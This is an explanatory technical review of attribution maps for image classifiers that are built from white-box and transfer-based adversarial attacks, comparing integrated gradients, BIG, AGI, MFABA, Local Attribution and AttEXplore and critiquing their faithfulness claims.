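# Faithfulness of attribution maps under transfer-based and white-box adversarial attacks

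## Attribution maps, adversarial attacks and substitute models

An attribution map scores how much each feature of an input contributed to a model's output. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and people view the map as a heatmap over the image. These maps help explain why a neural network put an image in one class rather than another. For instance, a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a diagnostic network to its recommendation.

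An adversarial attack changes an input slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Most attacks use the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input, as do many attribution maps. Several recent methods therefore build the map from an attack. They alter an image step by step until the predicted class changes, and add up the gradients along the way. They normally attack the target model, the one whose decision the map should explain. It is much less clear how good the map is when the attack runs on a different model or is designed to favour examples that fool many models at once.

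### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

The simplest gradient-based map is the saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) proposed for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear model. If the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$, then the size of each weight in $w_c$ tells us how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

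$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The saliency map is the absolute value of this gradient at each pixel (for a colour image, the largest value across the colour channels). Computing it takes one backward pass through the network. Simonyan and colleagues also interpret the gradient's large entries as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most, which is information an attacker would want.

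The gradient describes the network only near the image, so it can give misleading attributions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat after that. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so a saliency map assigns $x$ zero importance, although $x$ is the function's only input.

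Their alternative, integrated gradients, collects gradients over a whole path. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline to the input $x$, and the score of feature $i$ for a network $F$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

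In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its integral is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives $x$ a score of 1, exactly the change in output. On real networks, a sum approximates the integral, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5% of it.

They defend the method with axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have. *Sensitivity* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The saliency map fails it, as the example shows. *Implementation invariance* requires identical maps for two networks that compute the same function, however differently engineers have built them. *Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the change in output:

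$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Completeness implies sensitivity, since a feature that is alone in differing has to carry the whole change.

These axioms do not force the path to be straight. For any smooth path $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input, the scores

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha$$

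satisfy all three, and different paths can give very different maps. Take $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Along the straight line $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so $x_1$ gets all the credit. Raise $x_1$ first and $x_2$ afterwards, and the output moves only during the second leg, so $x_2$ gets all of it. Both maps are complete.

Sundararajan and colleagues single out the straight-line path by also requiring that features with identical roles and identical values receive identical scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, cautions that the uniqueness results for integrated gradients all fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The axioms therefore leave a good deal open, which allows a method to follow the path of an attack instead.

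### The baseline problem

Integrated gradients explain the difference between an image and a baseline, so the map depends on both. Because each attribution includes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a black pixel scores zero under a black baseline, however heavily the network relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the model scores near zero and that contains no signal. They acknowledge that either a black image or one of pure noise would do.

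In *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, which presents the AttEXplore++ method, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object that any such choice of baseline is arbitrary. If we accept only baselines that change the model's decision, attribution becomes a search for the features that flip that decision. An adversarial example made from the image is then a natural baseline, because the model determines it.

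"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, warns against adversarial baselines. Its example is a picture of something other than an elephant, such as a microscope, perturbed until the network gives "elephant" a score of zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attribution map may contain artifacts of the constructed image. The warning does not apply directly to attack-based maps, which are made by perturbing the image being explained, so the difference between the original and perturbed images contains no unrelated object. But the general concern still applies, because the map should reflect the input and the model, and a badly made adversarial example could leave traces of the attack in it.

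### How an attack makes an adversarial example

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, describe an adversarial example as an input that someone has modified very slightly in order to make a classifier get it wrong. A perturbation budget $\epsilon$ makes "slightly" precise. Most often it caps the change to any single pixel (the $L_\infty$ norm). On the usual scale from 0 to 255, Kurakin and colleagues kept to $\epsilon \le 16$ in most experiments, because people perceive such changes as faint noise, if they perceive them at all. Within the budget, the attack looks for

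$$\max_{\|x_{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x_{adv}, y),$$

where $y$ is the correct class and the loss $L$ grows as the model's probability for $y$ falls. If the loss rises far enough, the image crosses the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Nothing guarantees that it will.

Their basic iterative method (BIM) climbs the loss in small steps. It starts at the original image, $x_0 = x$, and repeats

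$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(x_t, y))\}.$$

At each step the attack computes the gradient of the loss at the current image and keeps only its sign, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. Clipping then pulls back any pixel that has left the budget or the valid range. For $\epsilon = 16$, Kurakin and colleagues took 20 steps of size 1. The AttEXplore++ paper sets $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ for $T$ steps, which is just enough for a pixel to reach the edge of the budget. The images $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$ form the attack path. This path can bend because the attack recomputes the gradient at each step, whereas integrated gradients follows a straight line.

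Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same step as BIM but a different starting point. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) regard BIM-style multi-step attacks as essentially PGD, but their experiments start from random points inside the budget. Code libraries also distinguish the two by the random start. *Torchattacks* (2020) adds uniform random noise to the image before the first PGD step, and *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements BIM as PGD under the $L_\infty$ norm without the random start.

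PGD's random start matters for attribution. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images of handwritten digits and small photographs. The runs ended with nearly the same loss, but the angles between pairs of perturbations were close to 90°. Many quite different perturbations can therefore fool a network about equally well, and a single run finds one of them. An attribution map that follows a single run may depend on where that run began.

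### Attacks on the target and attacks on a substitute

BIM and PGD both need gradients, and computing gradients normally requires access to a model's parameters. A white-box attacker has that access and uses the target model's gradients. But attackers often lack this access, for instance when a company offers a classifier only through an online interface. In a transfer-based attack, the attacker makes the adversarial example on a different model, the substitute model, and then applies it to the target.

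*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports an early demonstration in which researchers trained substitute models using 800 queries to each of two commercial classifiers. Amazon's system misclassified 96.19% of the resulting adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. The substitute in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) also learned from labels supplied by the target. An attacker can avoid querying the target by using an existing model for the same task. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) review more than a hundred transfer-based attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and describe them as needing no interaction with the target. They call the substitute the "surrogate" and the target the "victim". With or without queries, the attacker computes gradients on the substitute.

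Adversarial examples made on one model often fail to fool another. Wang and colleagues ran BIM on the convolutional network ResNet-50, using 1,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16 on the 255-point scale. The examples fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. They fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, Inception-v3 17.7%, and ViT, which has a quite different transformer architecture, only 7.5%. Low transfer rates like these led researchers to develop transferability-enhancing attacks, which add ingredients such as momentum or random image transformations so that the examples fool more models. These attacks can also be run directly on the target model, without a substitute.

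Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, propose that adversarial examples transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar fragile patterns, so a perturbation that disturbs those patterns in one model also disturbs them in the others. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distances between models' decision boundaries on digit recognition and malware detection. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the data point, so an example pushed slightly past one boundary tends to cross the other. They also built a variant of the digit task on which examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic models, which shows that transfer is common but not guaranteed.

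### Faithfulness, and the open question

A map is faithful if it agrees with what the explained model computes, whether or not it looks right to a person. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlight the leaf. A test that counts only the pixels inside a box around the butterfly would mark this as an error, even though the network may well use the leaf.

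Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed training images so that a standard network misclassified them, then relabeled each image with the class the network had predicted. Every new label looked wrong to a person, but a network trained on these images classified unmodified test images with good accuracy. Networks can thus rely on patterns that people cannot see, and a faithful map of such a network might look like noise. Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model, usually by adding or removing the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how the model's confidence changes.

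In principle, a faithful map should depend only on the target model. *AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of AttEXplore++, gives a reason to use other models as well. It argues that training images mostly lie far from the decision boundary, so the boundary's exact position near a given image may be partly an accident of training. An example that can cross the boundaries of several models should therefore be a more reliable guide to which features matter. But the same paper says that attribution has to explain a model under its current parameters, and those parameters include any accidents of training. If the target's decision depends on such an accident, a map that smooths it out is less faithful.

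In the AttEXplore++ paper, Zhu and colleagues add a practical motive by observing that a network's parameters are often inaccessible in real settings. Transfer-based attacks can make good adversarial examples without them, but as of December 2024, how well such examples work for attribution had not been fully explored. Their success as attacks does not show that they work well for attribution. An attack succeeds if the target model misclassifies the final image, but an attribution map also depends on the gradients along the path to that image, and two models could misclassify the same image while responding to different pixels.

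"Attribution under attack" can refer to two things. The attack can be a tool for producing the explanation, as it is here. The image is then an ordinary photograph, and the attack is used only to generate gradients. If the attack uses a substitute model, the substitute's gradients may enter the map. Most of the literature seems to concern attacks as tools, and Zhu and colleagues list five attribution methods based on adversarial examples, including the forerunner of their own. The phrase can also refer to explaining an image that someone has already tampered with, to find out whether a map of it still shows what the model relies on. In that case a substitute model is used only to help make the image, and the map can still come entirely from the target.

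## How a white-box attack produces an attribution map

Integrated gradients can use an adversarial example as the baseline, but what the resulting map explains is less obvious because this baseline still contains nearly all of the image's signal.

Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, answer that classifying an image also means telling it apart from every other class. Let $f_k$ be the network's probability for class $k$ and $y$ the class it predicts. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero:

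$$\nabla f_y(x) = -\sum_{k \neq y} \nabla f_k(x).$$

A small change that raises the predicted class's score therefore lowers the total score of the other classes by the same amount. An adversarial example of class $k$ shows what has to change in the input for the network to predict $k$. A map that uses this example as its baseline shows which pixels keep the network from predicting $k$.

Unlike a black baseline, an adversarial baseline can differ from the image at black pixels. But the resulting map accounts only for the drop in class score between the image and a point just over the decision boundary. A black baseline usually reduces the score to almost nothing, so its map accounts for nearly the whole score.

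### The general form

Suppose an attack moves the image through $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$. At each step, multiply the change in a feature by the gradient of some output $f$ with respect to that feature, and add up the products:

$$A_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (x_{t+1,i} - x_{t,i})\,\frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ABE*, build a software framework for attribution around this sum. Its users can plug in any rule for changing the image, because the argument for completeness does not depend on the rule. Over a short step, $f(x_{t+1})$ is approximately $f(x_t)$ plus the change in each feature times its gradient. Add these approximations over all steps, and the intermediate values cancel, leaving

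$$\sum_i A_i \approx f(x_T) - f(x_0).$$

The proof in the ABE paper uses an equals sign here, but the equality holds only if $f$ is linear along each step. With a few large steps on a real network, the sum of the scores can differ considerably from the total.

The sign depends on the choice of $f$. If $f$ is the loss, which the attack raises, a positive score means that changing the pixel helped the attack. If $f$ is the probability or score of the predicted class, which the attack normally lowers, the method negates the attribution. This is equivalent to following the path from the adversarial example back to the image, the direction integrated gradients use.

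Boundary-based integrated gradients run the attack first and then add up gradients along a straight line to the adversarial example. Other methods add up gradients during the attack, along its bent path. Zhu and colleagues argue in their AttEXplore++ paper that the bent path explains the non-linear parts of a network better than a straight line does.

### Boundary-based integrated gradients

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, start from a linear classifier with two classes, which has a flat decision boundary. They argue that only the boundary's normal vector, the direction perpendicular to it, explains the classification faithfully. Moving in other directions can also raise the score, but the part of that movement parallel to the boundary doesn't affect the decision.

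A network with ReLU units is piecewise linear. Its input space splits into many regions, the network is linear inside each one, and the decision boundary consists of flat segments. The gradient at an image is perpendicular to the boundary that the image's own region would have if it extended far enough. That boundary may not exist. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the nearest adversarial example $x'$ and compute the gradient there, which gives a *boundary-based saliency map*. Since this captures only one segment, and an image usually has many segments nearby, they also propose boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG):

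$$\mathrm{BIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

This is integrated gradients with $x'$ as the baseline. Here $f_c$ is the predicted class's score before softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. The gradient is constant inside each region, so the integral is the average of the gradients in the regions the line crosses, weighted by the fraction of the line in each.

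Finding the exact nearest boundary point is NP-hard for piecewise-linear networks and impractical for large ones. BIG instead runs PGD, AutoPGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks and keeps the closest adversarial example they find within a time budget. The map uses only this end point, not the path the attack took to reach it.

Wang and colleagues illustrate BIG's advantage over a fixed baseline with a photograph of a white dog and a black dog that the network labels "Labrador retriever". Integrated gradients didn't show clearly which dog mattered for the label, because pixels that contrast with the baseline tend to get higher scores. BIG highlighted the black dog, and a counterfactual experiment gave the same result.

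BIG's main weakness is that $x'$ is only the closest point the search found. PGD's result depends on where it starts, and different starts can lead to points that are nearly the same distance from the image but differ from it in quite different pixels. Because each pixel's attribution includes the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, the resulting maps differ too. BIG avoids the arbitrary choice of a baseline colour, but its map still depends partly on the search.

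### Adversarial gradient integration

Pan and colleagues' own method, adversarial gradient integration (AGI), follows the attack path and uses a separate attack for each of several false classes. For a false class $k$, one run goes as follows:

1. At the current image $x_t$, compute the gradient of the false class, $\nabla f_k(x_t)$, and the gradient of the predicted class, $\nabla f_y(x_t)$.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises $f_k$.
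3. Multiply each pixel's movement by its predicted-class gradient, and subtract the product from the pixel's score.
4. Stop when the network predicts $k$, or after a maximum number of steps.

The score of pixel $i$ from this run is

$$\mathrm{AGI}^{(k)}_i = -\sum_t \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial f_k(x_t)}{\partial x_i}\right)\frac{\partial f_y(x_t)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The attack changes the image in the direction that raises the false class's score. Each pixel's credit depends on how its change affects the predicted class's score. A pixel gains credit if its change raises the false class's score and lowers the predicted class's score, and loses credit if its change raises both.

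The final map adds up the results of the runs, one for each false class sampled. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, which leaves 999 false classes for every image, so Pan and colleagues draw 20 of them at random and allow about 20 steps of size 0.05 for each. They report that the maps become clearer as the sample grows from one class to about ten and change little afterwards. On a 2016-era graphics card, explaining one image took about 15 seconds, or less than one second with the runs in parallel.

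The map from a single run depends on the alternative class the attack moves towards. In a picture of a koala, the run towards "toilet tissue" highlighted only the animal, while the run towards "polecat" also highlighted the tree trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because koalas live in trees and polecats do not, but that is a guess about the network.

They defend the bent path by arguing that a network's last layer is usually linear in the features computed by the layer before it, so the most direct way to change a class score is to follow a straight line in feature space. They claim that following the gradient in pixel space traces out that line, but in general it does not. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels and $w$ is the direction of steepest ascent in feature space, a gradient step in pixel space changes the features in the direction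 $JJ^Tw$, which is parallel to $w$ only in special cases. The algorithm also keeps only the gradient's sign to avoid getting stuck, which bends the path further. The better support for the attack path is empirical. In their illustration, replacing it with a straight line from the same adversarial examples gave sparser heatmaps, although sparser heatmaps are not necessarily less faithful.

The sum over classes has a similar gap. Pan and colleagues assume, by analogy with the zero-sum rule for gradients, that telling the image apart from all the false classes amounts to classifying it. But that rule holds at a single image, and the runs towards different classes soon reach different images. Each run's scores add up to roughly the drop in $f_y$ between the image and that run's end point, so a map over 20 classes adds up to roughly 20 such drops rather than one difference between an image and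 a baseline. This is probably why the ABE paper lists AGI as complete only locally.

Wang and colleagues also object that AGI's path violates symmetry, the requirement that singles out the straight line for integrated gradients. Two pixels may affect the predicted class in the same way but the false class differently. The attack then changes them by different amounts, so their attribution scores can differ.

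### MFABA

In *MFABA* (More Faithful and Accelerated Boundary-based Attribution), Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) drop the false classes as targets. Their attack raises the loss $L$ of the predicted class and crosses whichever boundary it meets. They argue that a targeted attack can miss the relevant boundary, because if the image lies next to class B, pushing it towards class C reveals little about the boundary with B.

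MFABA also corrects the general sum for the bending of the loss surface. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the loss at $x_t$ and $\Delta_t$ for the step $x_{t+1} - x_t$. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x_{t+1}) \approx L(x_t) + g_t^T\Delta_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta_t^T H_t \Delta_t,$$

where $H_t$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives. For an image with 150,000 pixel values, this matrix is far too large to compute. But $H_t\Delta_t$ is approximately the change in the gradient over the step, $g_{t+1} - g_t$, and the attack computes both gradients anyway. Substituting this in, we get

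$$L(x_{t+1}) - L(x_t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(g_t + g_{t+1})^T\Delta_t,$$

and the score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{MFABA}_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \tfrac{1}{2}(g_{t,i} + g_{t+1,i})(x_{t+1,i} - x_{t,i}).$$

Each step uses the average of the gradients at its two ends, which is the trapezoid rule for integrals. Zhu and colleagues compared the sum of the scores with the actual change in loss. On a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the averaging cut the error from 0.102 to 0.042. (The printed formula for this error is a plain ratio, which would be 1 for a perfect map, so the figures presumably measure the distance from 1.) A smaller error means the map is closer to complete, but the credit could still be assigned to the wrong pixels.

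Each step is either "smooth", using the sign of the gradient as BIM does, or "sharp", dividing the gradient by its length so that pixels with larger gradients move further. Both versions stop as soon as the predicted label changes, typically after 3 to 10 steps, or when they reach a maximum number of steps, which was 50 in the experiments. The method is fast mostly because it stops early and reuses the attack's gradients.

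Zhu and colleagues criticise BIG because the loss may fall below its value at the original image along the straight line to the boundary, and they consider gradients from such points misleading. In their comparison, heatmaps looked clearer without these points, but visual clarity is weak evidence of faithfulness.

The MFABA paper also criticizes BIG for using the score before softmax. Suppose an attack changes the scores of classes A, B and C from (0.40, 0.50, 0.55) to (0.50, 0.65, 0.60). The prediction moves from C to B even though C's score rises. BIG's map for C would then add up to 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05, as if the image's features counted against its original class. MFABA instead uses the probability after softmax, which falls for C from about 35.6% to 33.8%.

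MFABA's weakness is its end point. Raising the loss leads to a decision boundary, but not necessarily the nearest one, and the last step may overshoot it. If the attack ends without changing the label, MFABA still returns a map, but that map describes only a rise in loss, not a change in the model's decision.

### Local Attribution

BIG, AGI and MFABA all aim to cross the decision boundary. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration*, consider this a mistake. They observed that an image often loses its original class after two or more attack steps, and they argue that gradients collected from then on tell us little about the original decision.

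They call such images out-of-distribution, meaning that the network no longer makes its original decision on them. This unusual definition makes every successful adversarial example out-of-distribution, including one that no person could tell from the original. The worry is reasonable for images far from the original, and it applies fairly strongly to AGI, whose published algorithm has no perturbation budget, so 20 steps of 0.05 can move an input value by 1. It is less convincing for images just past the decision boundary, where the gradients still reflect how the target model separates two classes.

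Their method, Local Attribution (LA), stays close to the image. Feature $i$ may change by at most $\epsilon_i = x_i/s$, with $s = 20$ in the main experiments, so by 5% of its value. Averaging over random points in this box would not work, since to a first approximation the loss rises at some points as much as it falls at others, and the average change is zero. LA uses attack steps to pick a direction:

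$$x^{(n)} = x + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L(x^{(n-1)}, y)\big).$$

Each new point starts from the original image $x$ and takes only its direction from the previous point. The attack therefore moves between corners of a small box around the image. LA multiplies each half-step by its gradient and adds the result to the map.

LA then repeats this with targeted attacks on other likely classes and subtracts their contributions. For every class $k$ except the correct one, the derivative of the loss with respect to the class's score is its probability $p_k$, so classes with low probabilities have little effect on an untargeted attack on a confident network. LA uses targeted attacks because they give the chosen class a much larger weight. The formula for the targeted step correctly moves the image towards the chosen class, but the published pseudocode has the opposite sign.

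LA stops after a fixed number of rounds, 20 for most networks, whether or not the label has changed. It is designed to work without crossing a decision boundary, but this also limits it, because the map measures how sensitive the loss is near the image, which may differ from what would change the decision. The step size $x_i/s$ reflects Zhu and colleagues' assumption that larger input values tolerate larger changes, but it also means that a feature with value zero cannot change and scores zero. If zero represents black, black pixels receive no attribution, as happens with a black baseline.

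### The sign-step identity

Many of these attacks take steps of the form $\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)$. If the method also accumulates the same gradient $g_t$, the general sum simplifies. A number times its own sign is its absolute value, so

$$A_i = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t,i})\,g_{t,i} = \alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}|g_{t,i}|.$$

Each term is an entry of a saliency map computed for the loss instead of a class score. The attribution map is therefore a sum of saliency maps along the attack path, and the attack affects it only by determining where the gradients are evaluated. The first map in the sum is the saliency map of the original image, so it is the same for every such attack that starts from that image.

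The ABE paper derives the same product to justify sign steps. Among all steps that move no pixel by more than $\alpha$, the sign step raises the loss most, to a first approximation, and the rise is $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute gradients. That makes it a good attack step but not necessarily a good basis for an explanation. The scores can no longer be negative, so pixels that support the decision look the same as pixels that oppose it.

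Take three features that start at 0.5, a step size of 0.1 and two steps.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Value after step 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Score from step 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Gradient after step 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Value after step 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Score from step 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Total score** | **0.3** | **0.4** | **0.05** |

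Feature 2 gets the highest score although it ends where it began. A straight-line path between the same end points would give it a score of zero, because its factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ is zero. The high score may be right if the feature's importance really changed along the way, but it may also come from steps that are too large. The loss could have a peak between 0.4 and 0.5. The feature would then cross the peak twice with no net gain in loss, while the sum would include two rises. MFABA's averaging partly guards against this. The gradients at the two ends of step 1 average to 1, so the feature's contribution to that step becomes −0.1 instead of 0.1.

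Clipping breaks the identity. With a perturbation budget of 0.15, feature 1 could move only 0.05 in the second step, and its total would fall to 0.25. Choosing $\alpha = \epsilon/T$ avoids this, but pixel values are still clipped to their valid range. A white pixel cannot get brighter, so it receives no attribution in a step that would brighten it, whatever its gradient. An implementation that ignored the clipping and kept adding $\alpha|g_{t,i}|$ would preserve the identity, but it would attribute importance to pixels for changes that were not made.

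The identity also fails when the scores use a different class's gradient from the one that sets the step, as in AGI. Suppose the false-class gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), so the features move by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted-class gradient is (−1.5, −0.5, 0.4). The scores are then (0.15, −0.05, −0.04). Their sizes still equal the step size times the absolute gradient of the predicted class, but a score is positive only where the two gradients have opposite signs. With only two classes, the signs are always opposite because one probability is 1 minus the other, so AGI reduces to the identity. With a thousand classes, AGI keeps information about direction that a sum of absolute gradients loses.

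MFABA's sharp steps multiply each gradient by itself, so squares replace absolute values before the averaging. This gives more weight to pixels with large gradients. In LA, the untargeted part follows the identity exactly, with $x_i/2s$ in place of $\alpha$. The targeted part subtracts absolute gradients of the same form, so a pixel to which the other classes are very sensitive can have a negative score.

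## How transferability-enhancing attacks change the map

BIG, AGI, MFABA and LA compute each attack gradient only at the current image. Attacks designed to transfer often alter that image in several ways, compute a gradient for each altered copy and step in the average direction, which makes the step depend less on the model's quirks at any one point. If the attribution method also adds the averaged gradient to the map, the map changes even when the attack is computed on the target model itself.

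### AttEXplore

Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, trace AttEXplore's image alterations to the spectrum simulation attack, which Long and colleagues designed to make adversarial examples transfer better. The attack changes an image's frequencies using the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns, each with a coefficient. Broad patterns carry overall shape, and fine ones carry edges and texture. The inverse transform (IDCT) turns the coefficients back into pixels without loss.

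One step goes as follows:

1. Add random noise to every pixel of the current image $x_t$.
2. Apply the DCT and multiply each coefficient by its own random factor, with mean 1.
3. Apply the IDCT to get an altered copy of the image, a variant.
4. Make $N$ variants this way, compute the gradient of the loss at each, and average the gradients.
5. Move every pixel by a fixed amount $\eta$ in the direction given by the sign of the average.
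6. Multiply each pixel's movement by its average gradient and add the product to the map.

The three equations that Zhu and colleagues give for the variants, the average gradient and the step are

$$x_t^{(i)} = \mathrm{IDCT}\Big(\mathrm{DCT}\big(x_t + \tfrac{\epsilon}{255}\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big) \odot \mathcal{N}(1,\sigma)\Big),$$

$$g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L(x_t^{(i)}, y)}{\partial x_t^{(i)}}, \qquad \Delta_t = \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t),$$

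where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The map is the sum of $\Delta_t \odot g_t$ over all steps.

A two-pixel example shows what the frequency change does. If the pixels have brightness 0.6 and 0.2, their DCT coefficients are, up to a constant, their sum, 0.8, and their difference, 0.4. Multiplying the sum by 1.1 and the difference by 0.8 gives 0.88 and 0.32, which correspond to pixels of 0.60 and 0.28. Each factor changes both pixels in a coordinated way, whereas ordinary noise changes them independently.

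Zhu and colleagues use 20 variants and 10 steps, so one map takes 200 gradients. Their $\epsilon$ of 48 gives the added noise a standard deviation of about 19% of the pixel range. This $\epsilon$ sets only the noise. It is not a perturbation budget, and the equations do not limit how far the image can move.

The published settings give no value for $\eta$, and they list a momentum of 1.0 and a "mask control parameter" $\rho$ of 0.5 that appear in none of the equations. They also give $\sigma$ as 16. Random factors with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 16 would destroy the image, so either $\sigma$ is on the 255-point scale or the code uses $\rho$ to set the spread. Yavari and colleagues reimplemented AttEXplore to compare it with FAMPE, their variation on it, and chose $\sigma = 16/255$ and $\eta = 0.05$. With these values, about 95% of the factors lie between 0.88 and 1.12, and ten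 steps can move an input value by up to 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues considered computing the map from either the average gradient that sets the step or a fresh gradient at the current image, as AGI does. They chose the average because they wanted a smoother, more robust path. By the sign-step identity, the map is then $\eta\sum_t |g_t|$.

AttEXplore averages the gradients before taking the absolute value, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. For example, a pixel whose gradients at four variants are 3, −3, 2 and −2 scores zero in that step. A pixel with a gradient of 0.5 at all four variants scores $0.5\eta$, although the first pixel's gradient is at least four times as large in magnitude at every variant. AttEXplore therefore favours pixels whose effect on the loss keeps the same direction across the variants. SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image,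 has a similar effect. AttEXplore adds the frequency changes and repeats the averaging along an attack path.

### Changing the image in place of the parameters

Zhu and colleagues interpret the variants differently. They want to know how the decision boundary moves when a few parameters change, but systematically adjusting the parameters of a large network is impractical. They argue that changing the input can stand in for changing the model, so they call the procedure model parameter exploration.

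Their argument uses a linear model $y = w^T x$ with $w = [1, 2]$ and $x = [3, 4]$, so that $y = 11$. If we set the first parameter to zero, $w$ becomes $[0, 2]$ and the output falls to 8. If we set the first input to zero instead, $x$ becomes $[0, 4]$ and the output is again 8. They conclude that exploring $x$ is "to some extent" consistent with exploring $w$.

This also holds for the outputs of deep networks. The first layer of a network typically computes $Wx + b$. If a linear transformation $T$ changes the image to $Tx$, the layer computes $W(Tx) + b = (WT)x + b$, which is what a layer with weights $WT$ would compute from the original image. AttEXplore's frequency change is a linear transformation, and the added noise has the same effect as a change in $b$. The network's output for each variant is therefore exactly what a network with a different first layer would output for the original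 image.

But these networks all share their later layers with the target, and in a deep network those layers contain most of the parameters. The new first layer is also unusual, because a convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position and $WT$ generally does not. Separately trained networks differ in every layer, so the variants are a poor sample of the models an adversarial example might have to fool.

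Gradients are a more serious problem for the argument because two changes can produce the same output but different gradients. In the linear example, switching off the first parameter changes the gradient with respect to the input from $[1, 2]$ to $[0, 2]$, while setting the first input to zero leaves it at $[1, 2]$. A gradient-based attribution map would therefore give the first feature credit only in the second case.

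Applying the chain rule could fix this. If $T$ sets the first input to zero, the gradient of $w^T(Tx)$ with respect to the original $x$ is $T^T w = [0, 2]$, the same as the changed model's gradient. AttEXplore instead differentiates with respect to the variant. On the linear model, every variant has the gradient $[1, 2]$, so the exploration has no effect on the map.

On a deep network the variants do matter, because the gradient changes from one input to another. But AttEXplore averages the target's own gradient at 20 nearby inputs, which is better described as smoothing over inputs than as exploring other models. Zhu and colleagues report no experiment that compares the variants' gradients with those of networks with modified parameters.

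Good results for AttEXplore are therefore not evidence that its maps reflect what several models have in common. The maps may still be good, because smoothing might improve a map for reasons unrelated to parameters.

### The attacks in AttEXplore++

AttEXplore's frequency change is only one way to make an attack transfer better, and an appendix to the AttEXplore paper already reports tests of six other attacks in its place. In the AttEXplore++ paper, Zhu and colleagues generalize this substitution into a framework called AttEXplore+, in which any attack that computes gradients can supply $g_t$. AttEXplore++ is the framework with the attack they judged best for each model, so the name refers to two algorithms. One uses MIG, for Inception-v3 and the transformer ViT-B/16, and the other uses GRA, for ResNet-50, VGG-16 and the transformer MaxViT-T.

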